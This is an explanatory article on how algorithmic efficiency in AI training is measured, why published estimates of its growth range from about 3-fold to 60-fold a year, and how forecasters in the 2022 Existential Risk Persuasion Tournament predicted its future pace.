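# Expert forecasts of AI algorithmic progress: why forecasters disagree and whether fast rates can last

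## What algorithmic efficiency is and how its growth is expressed

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a system to a given level of performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists algorithmic advances, data and computing power as three inputs behind the progress of leading systems. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Computing power is fairly easy to count, but researchers usually have to infer algorithmic progress by comparing systems built at different dates. One early comparison found that the computation needed to reach a certain standard of image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. In 2022 a forecasting tournament asked participants how far that factor would rise by 2024 and 2030, and one team reported that its members disagreed most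 over whether such fast improvement would continue.

### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Training a neural network means running it on examples and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that its errors shrink. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, give a simple way to estimate it:

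training compute = 3 × FLOP per forward pass × number of examples × number of epochs

A forward pass computes the network's output for one example. A backward pass then calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes roughly twice as much computation. Together they take about three times the computation of a forward pass alone, hence the 3. An epoch is one complete run through the training data.

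Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the old score with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares the effect to inflation in reverse, since a fixed amount of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012. Amounts of compute from different years therefore need adjusting before they are compared. Efficiency is always measured for a particular task and a particular score on it. Statements about it usually concern catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what a leading model has already done, rather than how quickly the leading models themselves improve.

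Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a simple example. Suppose a later model uses twice the compute of an earlier one, and methods have meanwhile improved so that the same performance takes half the compute. Matching the later model with the earlier methods would have required 2 × 2 = 4 times the original compute, so effective compute has grown fourfold. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by the research group Epoch AI, treats efficiency as an exchange rate, the number of "effective FLOP" that one raw FLOP is worth. A better algorithm raises the value of every chip already installed, whereas benefiting from a better chip design requires buying new chips.

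The definition depends on how much compute the older methods would have needed, which nobody actually tests. METR imagines a team with the older algorithms and about three months to adapt them to the larger budget. Any figure for effective compute also depends on the chosen measure of performance, which, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, makes it harder to establish than training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the conventional model as C = A · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Estimates of A are therefore residuals, meaning whatever improvement the growth of compute leaves unexplained. The model also assumes that an algorithmic improvement is worth the same factor in a small training run as in a huge one. That assumption looks doubtful because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress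 in AI* (2025) found that much of the gain depends on scale.

### The measurement behind the figure of 44

The factor of 44 comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI. They objected that machine-learning papers tended to report record scores but not the computation needed to reach them. Scores on different tasks come in different units, and even on one scale equal gains are not equally hard. Going from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent accuracy is much harder than going from 89 to 94. Computer scientists who compare sorting methods avoid this problem by measuring how much computation each method needs to sort the same list. Hernandez and Brown did the equivalent for neural networks by fixing the level of performance and measuring the computation needed to reach it.

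They fixed performance at the level of AlexNet, a 2012 network that classifies photographs from a large labelled collection called ImageNet. AlexNet had set off the wave of interest in neural networks, and researchers still cared about ImageNet seven years later, so this choice gave a long series of results. The target was 79.1 per cent "top-5" accuracy, which is the share of test pictures for which the correct label is among the network's five highest-ranked guesses. A public re-implementation of AlexNet achieves this accuracy. The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0 per cent, possibly with a different way of cropping the test pictures.

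They then retrained fifteen networks, mostly using example code from the programming library PyTorch, with few changes to its suggested settings. These were AlexNet, VGG-11, GoogLeNet, three sizes of ResNet, ResNeXt-50, Wide ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, SqueezeNet, two MobileNets and three ShuffleNets. They got the figures for a sixteenth, EfficientNet-b0, from its creators. They calculated how many operations each network needed to match AlexNet's accuracy by multiplying the number of epochs it took by the images per epoch and the operations per image.

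The calculation can be redone from Hernandez and Brown's appendix. AlexNet needs 0.77 billion operations per forward pass and trained for 90 epochs on 1.28 million images. With the factor of 3, that makes 2.66 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. EfficientNet-b0 needs 0.39 billion operations per forward pass and reached the target in 4 epochs, which makes 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. AlexNet's total is 44 times EfficientNet-b0's.

The table lists the networks that have held the record, with dates and compute from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public leaderboard that followed the paper. A teraflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in one day at a trillion per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

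| Network | Date | Compute to reach the target (teraflop/s-days) | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from fewer FLOP per epoch | Total gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 3.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 0.71 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.28 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.15 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.12 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
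| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 0.069 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Most of the retrained networks never held the record for the least compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. Two of them, VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, needed more compute than AlexNet itself, although VGG-11 ended up more accurate. The factor of 44 is therefore based on the most efficient network known at each date. The typical new network needed more compute than that, since its designers were mostly trying to improve accuracy.

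Some of the choices behind the number affect it considerably. AlexNet had reached 78.8 per cent by epoch 62 and gained only 0.3 of a percentage point in its last 28 epochs. If its creators had stopped at epoch 62, Hernandez and Brown calculate, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. They also made the size of the adjustments shrink smoothly during training, because under the standard schedule many of the newer networks hit the target at exactly epoch 31, when the adjustments suddenly became ten times smaller. Smoothing often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

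Other considerations suggest the estimate is too low, and Hernandez and Brown gave these more weight. Only AlexNet had been tuned for AlexNet's level of accuracy; the designers of later models cared about final accuracy, not how soon training passed 79 per cent. Counting operations also leaves out gains from lower-precision arithmetic and fuller use of the chips. Most importantly, the series starts with AlexNet, so it omits AlexNet's own gain over the methods of 2011. Scaling up those methods to reach the same accuracy might have taken enormously more compute.

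Efficiency in reaching the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, doubled about every 17 months, close to the AlexNet result. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer design needed 61 times less compute to match a system from three years earlier, which means efficiency doubled roughly every six months. Gains in the games Go and Dota 2 were even faster, but they covered a year or less and came largely from single research groups.

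In a part of the paper they call more speculative, Hernandez and Brown multiplied growth in efficiency by growth in compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency on the AlexNet target grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew by a factor of 7.5 million. They declined to forecast whether the efficiency trend would continue, because doing so credibly would be a substantial project of its own. They did describe a possible slowdown, in which efficiency would roughly double every five years.

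### One rate in four units

Writers on the subject express the same growth in at least four ways and switch between them with little warning. One is the cumulative factor, F, over a number of years, T. For AlexNet, F is 44 and T is 7, and the other three measures can be calculated from these two numbers.

- The factor per year is F^(1/T). Here 44^(1/7) ≈ 1.72, so efficiency grew by about 72 per cent a year.
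- Orders of magnitude (OOM) per year are log₁₀(F) / T. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Here log₁₀(44) ≈ 1.64, and 1.64 / 7 ≈ 0.235.
- The doubling time in months is 12 × T / log₂(F). Here log₂(44) ≈ 5.46, and 84 / 5.46 ≈ 15.4.

Hernandez and Brown themselves report a doubling time of 16 months. The difference is small, but it affects later calculations. With a 16-month doubling time, efficiency multiplies by 1.68 a year, or 0.226 OOM, and by 38 over seven years rather than 44. Erdil and Besiroglu, for instance, start from 16 months and calculate growth of 68.2 per cent a year.

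The factor of 44 is the total gain over the seven years from 2012 to 2019. It is easy to confuse with an annual rate, and the 2022 forecasting team mentioned above wrote of "a rate of 44X". If efficiency had risen 44-fold every year, it would have grown by a factor of about 320 billion over that period. The annual factor to be sustained is 1.7, which is fast by the standards of most technologies but not outlandish. Moore's law, the long-standing pattern in which the cost of computation halves every two years, is equivalent to an annual factor of 1.4.

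| Pace | Factor per year | OOM per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold in five years | 1.15 | 0.06 | 60 months |
| Moore's law | 1.41 | 0.15 | 24 months |
| 44-fold in seven years | 1.72 | 0.235 | 15.4 months |
| Twofold a year | 2 | 0.30 | 12 months |
| Sixfold a year | 6 | 0.78 | 4.6 months |

The last two rows are the ends of the range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes for more recent progress. OOM per year is the most convenient unit for forecasting because gains in OOM can be added, whereas growth factors have to be multiplied. A yearly gain of 0.5 OOM in compute and 0.2 OOM in efficiency gives 0.7 OOM in effective compute. The unit can also make disagreements look smaller than they are. If two forecasters differ by 0.1 OOM a year, their projections differ more than sixfold after eight years.

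All of these are averages, and progress in the AlexNet series was uneven. By the leaderboard's dates, a measurement at the start of April 2017 would have shown a 4.3-fold gain in just under five years, or one doubling every 28 months. MobileNet appeared that month and ShuffleNet in July, by which time the gain was 21-fold and the doubling time was 14 months. Some of the unevenness may come from the small number of networks tested, since OpenAI suspected that there were records it did not know about. Still, six data points are a weak basis for estimating a rate, and a forecaster who extrapolates from them is relying on a rate that depends heavily on the end date.

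### Percentiles, medians and superforecasters

In 2022 the tournament asked each participant for a 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a post Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. For example, someone who puts the 5th percentile of the efficiency factor at 60, the 50th at 200 and the 95th at 2,000 (the numbers are invented) sees a 5 per cent chance that the true value will be below 60, an even chance that it will be above 200 and a 5 per cent chance that it will be above 2,000. Analysts calculate the group median separately for each percentile by taking the middle answer. If three people give 80, 200 and 5,000 as their 50th percentiles, the median is 200, while the average would be 1,760, mostly because of one person's answer. Since the percentiles are calculated separately, the range from the group's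 median 5th to its median 95th percentile may not match any one participant's range, and Hadshar warns against comparing it directly with an ordinary confidence interval.

Some of the participants were superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting competitions, who are usually not specialists in AI. The rest were experts in fields that bear on existential risk. In a later survey, METR used the term "superforecaster" for people who had finished in the top 2 per cent in any year of a four-year tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, or who had done very well on the public platform Good Judgment Open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes superforecasters' record as one of accuracy "over short time horizons", but a question about 2030 put to them in 2022 required a forecast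 eight years ahead.

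## Why estimates of the past rate differ so widely

Forecasters who disagree about the future of algorithmic progress often start from different figures for its past. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, reports published estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over two years, those rates compound to compute savings of 9-fold and 3,600-fold. Yet the studies draw on overlapping sets of models, and several share authors. Much of the gap comes from what each study counts and how it fits a rate to the data.

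### Time trends fitted to many models

Hernandez and Brown measured progress towards a single target, AlexNet's accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu showed in 2022 how much the choice of target matters. By their estimate, the compute needed to identify 60 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly at the first guess halved every 7.7 months. For 80 per cent the halving time was 6.7 months, and for 88 per cent it was 0.67 months, or about three weeks. Early networks could reach an easy target with more compute, but they might never have reached a hard one with any amount, in which case nearly all the progress is attributed to newer algorithms.

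To avoid picking a threshold, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one equation to 124 image-recognition models at all levels of accuracy. They took at most three models from any paper, and they left out re-implementations of older models and networks designed by automated search. Their equation treats accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute (C) and one for effective data (D):

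accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

D has the same form, with the number of training images in place of compute. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The coefficient α_year is the benefit of one more year of research at fixed compute, and α_compute is the benefit of more compute with unchanged methods. Their ratio converts years into compute, so efficiency doubles every ln 2 × α_compute / α_year years. The fitted values of 0.154 and 0.159 give about 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the equation to resampled versions of the data and got a mean of 9 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.6 to 25.4 months.

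That is about 0.4 OOM a year, which Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting calculator, uses as its baseline. The estimate came out in December 2022, two months after the tournament ended. It also cannot show whether progress was slowing. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate because they judged their data too limited to show any change in it.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar method to text. They collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two standard collections of text used to test how well a model predicts the next word. They added terms for algorithmic progress to a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. The compute needed for a given error halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval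 of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is the source of the widely quoted figure of "3 times a year". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which cites a 2024 study, gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, nearly the same as that 95 per cent interval. The estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, which is further training to follow instructions or reason through problems.

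In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the study's lead author, keeps the central estimate of 3 times a year but, using updated data, widens the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times. Ho also accepts the economist Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 equation assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, the fit attributes to compute gains that came from better methods, and the estimate is too low. If they use less compute than their rivals, the estimate is too high. According to Ho, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the published one.

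### Benchmarks joined on one scale

Most benchmarks for language models are useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to the maximum, so no single benchmark covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability exceeds difficulty. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65. The calculation up to this point uses neither release dates nor compute.

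Compute comes in with the equation

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is now a model's capability number and F its training compute. The slope k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of those methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in recipe. They used three families from Meta, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each, and got an average of 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for the other models and found that among the most capable ones it had risen by 0.297 a year. An increase of Δb reduces the compute needed by a factor of exp(Δb/k), and exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

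The estimated rate of 6 times a year has a range from 1 to 50. Most of that uncertainty is in k, which measures how much capability extra compute adds and depends on twelve models. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which gives a rate of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives 20. A lower k gives a higher rate because, if extra compute adds less capability, better methods must account for more of the observed improvement.

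Other reasonable choices change the central estimate about as much, even with the same collection of benchmark scores. Estimating k from all models with known compute, rather than from single families, gives 2.7 times a year. This probably understates progress, because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so k includes some of the benefit of the methods. Following the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gives 9 times a year. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and date gives 20 times a year.

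### The cheapest model at each level

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses no equation for capability and instead tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach a given score. Aaron Scher wrote it for the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For thresholds of 5 points, 10 points and so on, Scher listed each model that reached the threshold with less training compute than any before it. The rate of catch-up progress at that threshold is the slope of a straight line through those models, with compute on a logarithmic scale.

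Twelve thresholds had enough models to fit a line, with models released from March 2023 to September 2025. The median slope is 1.21 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or 16-fold. Scher also calculated an average using subjective weights that favour thresholds with more models, and got 1.76 OOM a year, or 57-fold. The title rounds this up to 60.

The individual slopes run from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and no line has more than eight models on it. With so few models, chance differences in release dates can produce absurd estimates. In the benchmark paper, Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a saving of about 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year.

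A commenter on Scher's post objected that two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, had inflated the result. The commenter thought their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which made the models easy to beat. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim that these two models explained the result, but still considered the method unreliable because its slopes were so scattered.

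Scher and the commenter still had fairly similar expectations. Both forecast how much less compute a model would need to roughly match the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, one year later. Scher said 20-fold less, and the commenter said about 13-fold less. Scher's overall estimate of catch-up progress is also 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

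### A rate inferred from time horizons

METR measures how long a task an AI system can complete, using the time the task takes a skilled person. A system with a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take people an hour. From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a rate of algorithmic progress from that trend. They assumed that the horizon depends only on effective compute, so that

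growth of horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when compute rises by 1 per cent and methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and got about 0.45. They tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the horizons of the Qwen models from benchmark scores.

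In rounded figures, doubling every seven months is growth of 1.19 a year in natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.454 gives growth of 2.62 a year in effective compute. If training compute grew fourfold a year, it accounts for 1.39 of that, which leaves 1.23 for algorithms, or a factor of 3.4 a year. Whitfill and colleagues, working from the models themselves, got 3.5, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.9 to 37.

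The estimate is the progress left over after accounting for compute growth, so changing any input changes it a lot. If compute grew fivefold a year instead of fourfold, the rounded calculation gives a yearly rate of 2.7. Horizons may also have begun to double every four months in 2024, and at that pace the same calculation gives 24. Some of this faster growth came from models that reason at length before answering, which takes extra compute with each use. The formula leaves out that compute, so its benefit would show up as better training methods. Even so, the rate could have averaged 3.5 over six years and been much higher towards the end.

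### The estimates side by side

Work from 2026 has done little to narrow the range. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Improvements shared across the field raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart, or about 3.4-fold a year.

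Mertens and colleagues then looked for the smallest model that could reach a fixed, fairly low score. The compute needed fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. If these declines took the 2.2 years from January 2023 to March 2025, the annual declines were about 6-fold and 60-fold. The three annual rates, all from one dataset, cover nearly the whole range of published estimates.

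Gundlach and colleagues estimated the rate from prices, by tracking the cost of running a model that achieves a given benchmark score. They looked only at open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, to reduce the effect of changes in developers' profit margins, and they removed the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their result for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a fall in this adjusted cost by a factor of 3.2 a year.

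| Source | What is measured | Period | Data | Rate per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute for a given ImageNet accuracy | 2012 to about 2022 | 124 models | 2.5× (0.40 OOM) | 1.4–10× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining compute for a given error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | Over 200 evaluations | About 3× (0.4–0.5 OOM) | 1.8–5.3× (95%); 1.5–64× in the 2026 review |
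| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given capability on a joint scale | Up to 2025 | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | 6× (0.77 OOM) | 1–50× (across families) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training compute for a given METR time horizon | 2019–2025 | METR horizons; ε from two model families | 3.5× (0.55 OOM) | 1.9–37× (95%) |
| Scher | Least training compute for a given index score | 2023–2025 | 12 thresholds, 2–8 models each | 16× median, 57× weighted (1.21 and 1.76 OOM) | 2–200× around a personal estimate of 20× (80%) |
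| Mertens and colleagues | Compute for a given MMLU-Pro score, shared progress only | 2022–2025 | 809 models | About 3.4× (0.54 OOM) | None given |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given GPQA Diamond score, adjusted for hardware | Since 2023 | Open-weight models | 3.2× (0.51 OOM) | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 review | All training compute, including post-training | Recent years | Ho's judgement of the literature | 10× (1 OOM) | 2–50× (80%) |

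Several rows lie close to 3, but this may be partly luck rather than independent confirmation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post of February 2026, notes that three sources agree well: the 2024 study of text prediction, Gundlach and colleagues' study of prices, and a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The text prediction study concerns pretraining compute, though, while the price study concerns the cost of using a finished model, and these need not change at the same rate.

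Projections depend heavily on which estimate of past algorithmic progress they start from. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly gains of 1.5× from hardware, 2.5× from investment and 3× from algorithms, and conclude that effective compute grows about 10-fold a year. They call this conservative. With Ho's best guess of 10× for algorithms, it would grow almost 38-fold a year.

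### Where the spread comes from

Forecasters disagree partly about whether to measure the progress of followers or leaders. Scher measures followers, who know that the result is possible, often know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on text generated by the leader's model. Leaders lack these advantages, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. Followers can therefore catch up quickly even if algorithms contribute only modestly to the most capable systems, so a forecaster needs to know which kind of progress a question is about.

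Selecting the most efficient models also raises the measured rate. Mertens and colleagues found that among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. With so much variation, the best of fifty models will usually look more efficient than the best of five, even if the typical model has not improved. The number of published models grew quickly over these years, so some of the fall in minimum compute probably comes from having more models to choose from. Data errors have a similar effect, because an estimate of compute that is far too low creates a false record. Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold a year until Scher corrected a few such entries.

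Estimates also differ in how they treat distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of the language model BERT and took 3 per cent of the compute. Whoever trains the small model does save that compute, but the figure leaves out the compute used to train the large one. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled from their main estimate. Scher kept them because later developers will normally have existing models to learn from. This choice may matter less than it seems, since including distilled models in the benchmark study changed its estimate only from 6 to 5 times a year. However, developers often do not say whether they used distillation, so the data probably already included some distilled models.

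Post-training widens the gap between the older and newer estimates. The 2024 study of text prediction excludes it. Studies that use benchmark scores include the gains from post-training but usually omit some or all of the compute it used. Scher believes post-training took less than a tenth of pretraining compute for most of the models concerned, with Grok 4 as an exception. The gains may be large. Epoch AI's review cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved efficiency about 10-fold on some science and mathematics tests. A jump like that raises the measured rate for the year or two in which it happens, but it is weak evidence of how often such jumps occur.

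Developers also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which makes newer models look more capable than they are in ordinary use. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which leading companies publish their scores with benchmarks they ignore, and found that models appeared 0.12 capability units better on the published ones. This gap is small compared with the frontier's growth of 0.55 units a year, and it could be due to chance. Tuning may therefore inflate the estimated rates somewhat, but on this evidence it does not explain why they range from 3-fold to 60-fold.

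### One pair of models, two rates

Two of Alibaba's models show how far apart the definitions can be. Scher compares Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about seven and a half months later and reasons before it answers. The newer model does better on the benchmarks, yet training it took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly one-eleventh of the older model's 8.6 × 10²⁴. Measured by training compute, efficiency rose at least 11-fold in 7.5 months, which is an annual rate of 11^(12/7.5), or about 47-fold.

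Gundlach and colleagues measure the cost of using the models. To complete the Artificial Analysis index, the older model produces about 8.5 million tokens (the word fragments that language models write in), and the newer one produces about 60 million, most of them for reasoning. At the prices Scher considers most representative, the run costs about $3.40 with the older model and $38 with the newer one. By this measure, efficiency fell between the same two models because the cost rose 11-fold.

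The comparison of costs is rough. Prices for the same model differ several-fold between providers, and Scher suspects that the newer model costs the companies that run it less per token than its price suggests. The newer model also gives better answers, so the costs being compared are not for quite the same performance. But better estimates of compute or price would not make the two rates match, because the newer model saves on training partly by doing more computation each time someone uses it.

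## What forecasters predicted in 2022 and the reasons they gave

In question 48 of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), participants forecast the factor by which training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030. They started from the 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown had measured as of May 2019. An answer of 88 for 2024 would therefore have meant that efficiency doubled only once in five and a half years, after previously doubling about every 16 months.

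### The tournament and its participants

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022, with 169 participants and 172 questions on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the participants. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, gives 89 superforecasters, so one of the two posts probably has the numbers reversed.

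Participants went through a four-stage procedure. They worked in teams, discussed the questions in writing and could change their forecasts until 31 October. Each team also wrote a rationale summarizing its members' arguments. The institute wanted to encourage both accurate forecasts and arguments that would make other people's forecasts more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the idea was that the experts' knowledge, the superforecasters' skill at prediction and cash prizes for accuracy would bring the two groups to agree, but they still disagreed on most of the risks.

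Far fewer people answered the questions about computing. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, reports that 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of three such questions, including question 48. Between 14 and 21 experts answered each one, of whom only 5 to 7 specialised in AI. The others studied existential risk in general or worked on subjects such as biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate change. With so few AI specialists, one or two different answers could have changed their median a lot, so Hadshar pooled all the experts. As a result, the "expert" forecast of algorithmic progress comes mostly from people who don't specialise in AI.

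### The forecasts

Hadshar converted the answers into growth rates for use in models of AI timelines. For each group, Hadshar calculated the steady growth rate that leads from its forecast for the end of 2024 to its forecast for the end of 2030. The superforecasters' medians imply that efficiency doubles every 1.6 years. Their 5th and 95th percentiles give 0.09 and 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, and the experts' range is 0.15 to 0.23.

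| Forecast or trend | OOM per year | Doubling time | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 5th percentile | 0.09 | 3.4 years | 3.4-fold |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.19 | 1.6 years | 13-fold |
| Superforecasters, 95th percentile | 0.20 | 1.5 years | 16-fold |
| Experts, low end | 0.15 | 2.0 years | 8-fold |
| Experts, high end | 0.23 | 1.3 years | 24-fold |
| AlexNet record, 2012–2019 | 0.235 | 1.3 years | 26-fold |

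Every forecast in the table is below the past trend, although the high end of the experts' range almost equals it. Hadshar concluded that the forecasts implied much slower progress than in recent years, but was comparing them with Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of 0.4 OOM a year, which the participants could not have seen. The superforecasters' median is half that estimate but only about a fifth below the AlexNet record, which the participants did have. Some of their apparent pessimism about the future therefore came from a lower estimate of past progress.

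The growth rates also leave out everything before the end of 2024. Someone who expected efficiency to stay at 44 until then and afterwards double every 1.3 years would have the same rate as someone who expected the same doubling time throughout. According to Hadshar's summary of the teams' arguments, people who extrapolated the trend ended up above the median, and forecasts at or below the median assumed a slowdown. Part of that slowdown may fall between 2019 and 2024, which these rates don't cover.

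### Why a growth rate between percentiles is not a percentile of growth

Nobody asked the superforecasters about the growth of efficiency, so 0.09 to 0.2 OOM a year is not their 90 per cent interval for it. The figure of 0.2 comes from connecting their 95th percentile for 2024 to their 95th percentile for 2030, which usually gives a lower number than the 95th percentile of growth.

Suppose a forecaster expects a factor of 100 by 2024, with a 90 per cent range from 32 to 310. For the next six years she expects 16-fold growth, with a 90 per cent range from 3.5-fold to 72-fold. She thinks the two are unrelated, and both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The spread of her forecast for 2030 then follows from

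(spread in 2030)² = (spread in 2024)² + (spread of growth)²

Her ranges imply standard deviations of 0.3 OOM for 2024 and 0.4 OOM for total growth from 2024 to 2030, which give 0.5 OOM for 2030. Her 90 per cent range for 2030 is therefore about 240 to 10,500. Connecting the low ends of the 2024 and 2030 ranges, 32 and 240, gives growth of 0.145 OOM a year, and connecting the high ends, 310 and 10,500, gives 0.255. Her actual 90 per cent range for growth is twice as wide, at 0.09 to 0.31 OOM a year. With bell curves, connecting percentiles this way can make the growth range too narrow but never too wide.

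Group medians can also misstate the growth people expect, because a different person may give the middle answer at each date. If three people answer 60, 200 and 400 for 2024 and, in the same order, 5,000, 200 and 900 for 2030, the group medians are 200 and 900, which implies 4.5-fold growth. But the first person expects 83-fold growth, the second none and the third 2.25-fold, so the median of their growth forecasts is 2.25-fold, half as much. The 1.6-year doubling time has the same weakness.

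The superforecasters saw a substantial chance that progress would nearly stop and little chance that it would accelerate. Between 2024 and 2030, the ratio of their 95th percentile to their median rises by a factor of only 1.2, while the ratio of their median to their 5th percentile rises by a factor of 4. Their written reasons fit this, since most of the high forecasts assumed only that the old trend would continue.

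### Extrapolating from 44

Hadshar quotes the rationales of six teams on question 48, numbered 336 to 341. Team 340 set out its extrapolation in full. It assumed that efficiency would keep growing 44-fold every seven years, and it counted four years to 2024 and ten years to 2030:

- 44^(4/7) ≈ 8.69, and 44 × 8.69 ≈ 382 for 2024.
- 44^(10/7) ≈ 222.7, which the team cut to 222, and 44 × 222 = 9,768 for 2030.

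The arithmetic is right, but it starts the clock at the end of 2020. The factor of 44 dates from May 2019. From then to the end of 2024 is 5.58 years, and to the end of 2030 it is 11.58 years:

- 44 × 44^(5.58/7) ≈ 900 for 2024.
- 44 × 44^(11.58/7) ≈ 23,000 for 2030.

Leaving out those 19 months made both of the team's figures too low by a factor of about 2.4. But Team 336 used the right date, starting from 44 in May 2019. It put the pace at one doubling every 16 months, which gives about 800 for 2024 and 18,000 for 2030.

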